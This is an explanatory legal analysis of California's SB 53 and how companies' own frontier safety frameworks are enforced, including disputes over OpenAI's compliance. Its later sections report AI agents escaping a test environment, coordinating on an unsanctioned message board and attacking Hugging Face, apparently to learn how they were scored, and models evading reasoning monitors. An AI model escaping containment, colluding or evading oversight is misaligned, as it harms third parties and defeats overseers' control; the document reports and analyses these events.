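# California SB 53 and the enforcement of AI developers' own safety frameworks

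## What SB 53 requires and which companies it covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, is a state law on the safety of frontier AI models, the most powerful general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act made California the first US state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.

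SB 53 requires the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but the state attorney general can now sue a company that departs from its own. Whether this makes voluntary promises enforceable depends partly on which models the law covers and how much it leaves each company to decide.

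### From veto to signature

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. It would also have required annual independent audits and the reporting of safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

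Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. His veto message objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. He then convened a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

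The working group's approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Rules may entrench the wrong practices if they come too early and leave the public exposed if they come too late. The state therefore lets companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check it. Senator Scott Wiener took up the idea within weeks. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law on this model.

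Opponents still objected, and legislators made further concessions over the summer. According to a September committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025), legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

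Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology lobbying had weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions had been removed. Earlier bill texts support much of this, although the provisions were dropped at different times. The percentage penalties and the shutdown requirement were in SB 1047 but are absent from the Act, while audits remained in SB 53 until its last months. The Act does not make developers liable for harm their models cause. It penalizes developers that fail to publish or report what it requires, make false statements, or do not follow their own frameworks. It also preserves remedies under other laws, so an injured person can still sue under those. The loss of the audits probably matters most for "trust but verify", since they were the most direct means of verification.

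### The models and companies within the Act

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines its scope using the term "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

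Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. It then uses another 3×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that adjusts the model based on rewards for its attempts at tasks. The total is now 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model. If the company intended the second stage from the outset, it became a *frontier developer* as soon as training began, because that term covers anyone who has started to train such a model and intends to use that much computing power.

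It is less clear whether the law applies when one company takes another's model, trained with 8×10^25 operations, and adds the other 3×10^25 itself. The total must include the original run, which suggests that it does. But the same sentence of the statute refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, so a court might count only one developer's own work.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies must publish and follow a framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and companies without a frontier model have none, regardless of revenue.

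*Catastrophic risk* has a longer definition, and all its parts must be present together. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

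- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value does not count as property loss. A model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk under this definition only if harm on the stated scale is also foreseeable.

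A *critical safety incident*, the event that a developer must report, is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

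The narrowness of this list mattered in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state thought the episode did not meet the reporting threshold. That conclusion is unsurprising given the wording, because a break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage fits none of the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires deception of the developer, and the obvious victim here was a third party. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

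### The duties

The central duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
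2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model needs fresh disclosures;
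7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. running internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The statute lists these topics, but each company decides what to say about them. The statute gives no figure and names no test for the second topic, specifies no safeguard for the third, and sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. One developer could set its biological-weapons threshold at the point where a model helps a novice, and another at the point where it helps a trained virologist, and both would have covered the topic. The fifth topic, read literally, requires a company only to describe its approach to using outside assessors,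 not to hire any.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them without any official's approval. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change.

Ziosi and colleagues defend this flexibility as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to fixed rules. The drawback is that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Newsom has since moved towards the critics. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting proposals, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's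 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing. Because these are recommendations, the companies still write the standards for now.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the report that developers customarily issue with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive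 material, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can do so safely, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Because "deploy" means making a model available to third parties, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Large frontier developers must still send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

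Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also file reports. From 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary.

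The Act also prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or their management of that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. The Act exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

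Frontier developers may not silence or punish employees who raise concerns with the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with power to investigate. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, but California's general whistleblower statute still applies to everyone else. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. If an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a retaliatory act, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it.

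### The weakness of the compute threshold

Almost all of this depends on the 10^26 threshold. When the Act was new, lawyers expected the threshold to cover more companies over time. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick warned of "scope creep" as computing improved and investment continued.

By contrast, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the chief science officer of Anthropic, discloses that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the remark that many used "considerably less" and points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The statute also counts reinforcement learning, so extra training of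 the kind that pushed the 8×10^25 model over the threshold does not bring these models over it.

The Act covers Anthropic as a company if even one of its models exceeds the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, do, and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus do not. But most of the Act's duties apply to individual models. For a Claude model below the threshold, the Act requires no transparency report at release and no summary of the risks of internal use, the framework need not apply to it, and incident reports are optional. Anthropic can still cover such a model voluntarily, but the Legislature found that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient across the industry. The whistleblower chapter is an exception because it refers to foundation models of any size, but only if the employer also has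 a frontier model.

A developer whose models were all trained with under 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, and better training methods make it easier to stay below that threshold. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a company could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, the level a model must exceed for the statute to apply. His inputs are guesses, and one company's disclosure does not show how much compute its rivals use. Still, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models each year unless training compute grows at least as fast as efficiency.

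The figure is also hard to check from outside the company. Before the disclosure, Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold, but he has since lowered that estimate. State officials without access to a company's records would have the same difficulty.

The Legislature's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of stakeholders, how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can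 verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can tell early whether they will cross it because they budget their training in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a developer might learn only after training that its model had crossed it.

The department stopped accepting public input on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It cannot change the definitions itself, because its report goes to the Legislature, which must pass a bill. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause. A new threshold passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

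## What counts as breaking one's own framework

A large frontier developer can break the law over its framework in three ways. It can publish a framework that leaves out some of the ten required topics. It can fail to comply with the framework it has published. Or it can make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it can help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it has failed to comply, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it then writes in the system card that the experts tested the model, it has also made a false statement. If the company had left outside experts out of its framework, the framework would have been deficient, but the company could have released the untested model without breaking any promise.

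It may be hard to prove that a framework is deficient, because a sentence such as "we consult third parties where we judge it useful" might be enough to cover a topic.

### An honest misreading

The Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements. If a company honestly misunderstands its own framework, the exception may protect its mistaken claim that it complied, but it does not excuse the failure to comply.

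Suppose a company thinks a clause in its framework requires a safeguard only for highly autonomous models. It omits the safeguard for a less autonomous model and announces that it has complied. If a court later decides that the clause covered every model, the company may escape liability for the announcement, provided its reading was reasonable. But it has still failed to comply with its framework, because the section does not make compliance depend on what the company believed.

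Penalizing a developer for misreading its own framework in good faith is less harsh than it sounds, since the developer chose the words and could have changed them. Good faith might also reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. If the text is unclear, a court might adopt the developer's reading and find no breach. The penalty section has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt the developer, but they also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, which would help it.

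### Which document binds

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two safety documents. The duty to comply covers only the one that serves as the company's frontier AI framework under the Act.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January, Anthropic announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic again calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and says in a footnote that it deals with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk "in separate compliance frameworks".

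With version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Because that commitment was in the voluntary policy, dropping it did not breach the duty to comply. In the watchdog group the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher complains that the compliance framework is much thinner than the policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

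The Act can still apply to statements made under the voluntary policy, because it bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic wrote in a risk report required by its policy that it had a safeguard it lacked, the state could sue over the claim.

OpenAI separated its documents later and less clearly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards that each requires. On 28 May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), and designated it for the California law, stating that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". But OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

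The attorney general could argue that the new document incorporates the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the new document that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for governance details. But OpenAI also wrote that it would use the older framework where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements", which suggests that it did not mean to make all of that framework binding. The second reading seems more natural.

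The choice of document matters because the two require different responses to nearly the same capabilities. OpenAI copied the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity into the newer Frontier Governance Framework almost word for word, as "Tier 3". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule for Tier 3, only a general commitment not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI determines.

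This difference came up after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether they had. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and by July that was probably correct under California law. Even if the experts were right, OpenAI had made its promise to halt in the document that it had not designated under SB 53.

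It is harder to tell which framework bound OpenAI from January to May, when the Act already required a published framework but OpenAI had not yet issued the Frontier Governance Framework. When the Midas Project accused it of a violation in February, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant. In the answers reported by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, it did not argue that the document had no legal force. That defence would have been risky, because if the Preparedness Framework was not its SB 53 framework, OpenAI would have been in breach from 1 January unless it had published another one. The Preparedness Framework was therefore most likely the binding text when the first dispute arose.

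### GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model had reached this level. It treated the model as High as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached this level.

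The dispute is about the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For "large-scale internal deployment", the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability and deployed it without these safeguards. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card published with the model. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

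The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, where it introduces a scenario in which a model that is both skilled at hacking and autonomous escapes OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column applies the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a condition in that column but did not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

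OpenAI's reading still has some support. The column's heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only misalignment risk described in that row involves autonomy, so the safeguard would naturally apply only where that risk exists. Under a separate table, OpenAI will require a report on a model's misalignment safeguards if the model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any category. For cybersecurity, that rule would add little if every High model already needed the safeguards.

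The uncertainty also appears to predate the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, but added "probably". Its author thought long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger and called the framework unclear. So OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity in February, although the author's first reading was the same as the Midas Project's.

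Another part of the framework weakens OpenAI's defence. It lists arguments that the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. It would be odd to list lack of autonomy as a way of meeting the requirement if it meant that the requirement never applied. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied, written a safeguards report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and had its internal Safety Advisory Group review the argument.

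The system card suggests that OpenAI did not have a safeguards report on internal deployment. The company monitored its internal use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for such a report. A spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That judgment is relevant to whether the model was safe, but it does not replace the report.

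Suppose, though, that OpenAI's reading is correct. The outcome then depends on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI could not measure well. In the system card it acknowledged having no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks performed in a computer's command line. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from about 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
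- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.

Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI cannot rule out high autonomy, it must treat the model as highly autonomous. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had followed that principle for cybersecurity in the same document. It is weaker as a legal argument, because a company can be inconsistent without breaking its framework. The Preparedness Framework has no High level for long-range autonomy, and it leaves decisions about thresholds to "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

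On balance, the Midas Project's reading of the table is better. If a court agreed, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the missing safeguards, but it would help OpenAI defend its public statements, such as the spokesperson's remark that it was "confident in our compliance". Gallagher points out that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating" the associated safeguards, but admits on a later page that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. That might mislead someone who read only the introduction, but OpenAI did disclose the problem in the same document.

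OpenAI's reported answers do not include one other possible defence, that GPT-5.3-Codex took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, it was not a frontier model and the duty to comply did not apply to it.

Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar dispute before the Act took effect, which shows that even a numerical limit leaves room for argument about which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

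In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether it had published new evaluations, Google first pointed to those for the older model, then said it had carried out additional ones. If so, the remaining question was whether Google also had to publish them. That question is also central to the Midas Project's second complaint about OpenAI.

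### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, this time of the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving any of them a risk tier. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

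In its framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also committed to running evaluations before deployment that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, and to reviewing the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These commitments imply that staff will compare a model with the tiers, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the tier. Harmful manipulation has no numbered tiers, because OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory".

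OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. This answer is reasonable for two of the categories, cyber offence and biological and chemical weapons, where Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, anyone with both documents could work out that it belonged in Tier 3.

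The answer does not work for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is part of that risk, but it has no equivalent of the three tiers for a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. OpenAI states without qualification in the Frontier Governance Framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it departed from that framework.

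If OpenAI did make the estimate, the problem may be that its transparency reports omit the tier. Those reports must summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and a tier assigned in such an assessment seems to count as a result. The state could therefore have a case even though the framework contains no promise to publish tiers.

OpenAI could reply that it reported the substance without naming a tier. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* disclosed that Astra-class models could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. Such evasion is one element of Tier 2 for loss of control. The overview also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A court could accept this reply because the Act requires only a summary and does not mention tiers, but it would be harder to accept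 if OpenAI had never assessed loss of control as a whole.

OpenAI wrote one document for both California and the European Union, whose code of practice for AI covers a wider range of risks, including harmful manipulation. A court would probably treat the passages on manipulation as outside California's law. The framework that SB 53 requires is about catastrophic risk, and influence operations and election interference do not fit any of the kinds of incident in the statute's definition of that term. OpenAI also designated the document as its California framework only for risks "as defined under the TFAIA", its abbreviation for the Act. One could argue that the duty to comply covers everything in the published framework, since the statute does not limit it to certain passages. Even then, the passages on manipulation promise so little that a breach would be difficult to show.

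### Changing the framework

A company can remove a promise from its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require the justification to be sound.

Because the publication deadline runs from the change, a company may act under new rules before the public can read them. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have an outside test done before every release. On 25 February it formally removes the promise, on 1 March it releases an untested model, and on 27 March, the last permitted day, it publishes the new text. It has probably complied throughout, although the public could see only the old promise on the day of the release. The statute clearly allows the change to come before publication, though one could object that the published text should bind the company until it is replaced. If the company had assured customers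 on 1 March that it was following its published framework, that statement would have been false.

Now suppose the company releases the untested model on 1 March and removes the promise on 10 March. The release broke the framework that was in force at the time, and nothing in the section makes an amendment retroactive, so the new text protects only what the company does from 10 March onwards. A company relying on an unpublished change would therefore need records showing when it made the change. OpenAI should have such records, because its procedure is to present material updates to a board committee and record them in a changelog.

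A company might avoid the question by calling the change a clarification. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex when it explained its "intended meaning" in the system card and promised to make it more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. No amendment was needed if the old text already had that meaning. Otherwise, a note in a system card could not change the framework, because the Act requires the company to publish the modified version.

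The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, omits the disputed requirement. Its second tier for cyber offence uses the old High threshold but has no specific safeguards against misalignment. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework until then, replacing it was a material change that needed a justification. In its short announcement, OpenAI explained the new document's purpose but not why the requirement was missing.

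The replacement could not excuse a breach in February, but it weakened later complaints. After the Hugging Face attack, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could not reuse its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, however, the requirement Johnston was invoking was probably no longer in the framework that OpenAI had to follow under California law.

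## How the attorney general can enforce the law

If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for money. That power comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which makes a large frontier developer liable to a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish a document that the Act requires, or to send it to the state, or produces one that falls short of the requirements;
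- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind the Act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The section applies only to large frontier developers. The state would need another law to punish a smaller developer that neglects its duties under the Act.

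The section also provides no remedy other than money. It does not authorise a court to order a company to run a skipped test or withdraw a model. It gives people harmed by a breach no right to sue, although a separate chapter lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The state also cannot revoke a company's licence, because California does not require one to release a frontier model.

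### Counting violations

The section caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but does not define a violation, so the most a company could owe depends on how a court counts them. Suppose a company promises in its framework to rate every new model in four risk categories, and then releases three models without any ratings. If a court counts releases, there are three violations and the maximum is $3 million. If it counts missing ratings, there are twelve and the maximum is $12 million. The company could also argue that it made a single decision to stop rating models and owes at most $1 million.

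These figures are maximums. A court that found twelve violations but thought them minor could set the penalty at $250,000 each, for a total of $3 million. The number of violations matters most when the breach is serious and the court wants to impose a larger total penalty.

One episode can also involve more than one kind of violation. If a company skips a promised test and then claims to have run it, the state could seek one penalty for the breach and another for the false statement.

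Even $12 million is little to the largest developers. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $12 million in under three hours. To collect one day of OpenAI's revenue in penalties, the state would have to prove about 109 violations and win the maximum for each.

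### How the state would learn of a breach

Some breaches are visible in what a company publishes. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own system card. This method works best against candid companies. If OpenAI had written that all the required safeguards were in place, an outsider could not have checked the claim.

The public may not learn what happens to such a complaint. When Fortune (2026) asked about the Midas Project's allegations, the state would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

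Employees know more than outsiders about whether a company is following its framework, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover reports of any suspected violation. An engineer responsible for assessing catastrophic risk would therefore be protected in telling the attorney general that the company had skipped a promised test, even if the model was harmless.

Incident reports are less useful for finding breaches, because the deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring may discover it late or never. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. If those measures fail, the company may not know of any incident to report.

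The attorney general can also subpoena documents before filing a suit. A company that publishes a document with redactions must keep the unredacted version for five years, so investigators can compare what the public read with the full text. This duty doesn't cover other records. To find out whether a test took place, investigators would probably need test logs and internal messages, which a company may resist handing over. California had this problem when it investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

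### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents that could carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed research environment, but the state alleges that hundreds of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

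The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Even then, SB 53 probably did not require the company to report the attack, because it injured nobody.

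Many other incidents would fall outside the reporting duty for the same reason. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. As described, none of these incidents injured anyone.

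Because the state could not rely on an incident report, it had to ask for the information. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office also joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

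Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

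The state's central allegation is that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved deceptively, yet deliberately left out safeguards while training and testing them. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources, and that on another occasion agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

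Two further allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers and the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments. But SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which need not include all its internal policies, so the first allegation does not necessarily describe a violation of that duty.

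The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53's penalty section. SB 53 could still play a role, because the state can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of another statute, and the caption does not have to list that statute. However, Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the Unfair Competition Law claim without mentioning SB 53. It would therefore be wrong to treat the suit as the first action for SB 53 penalties.

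The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

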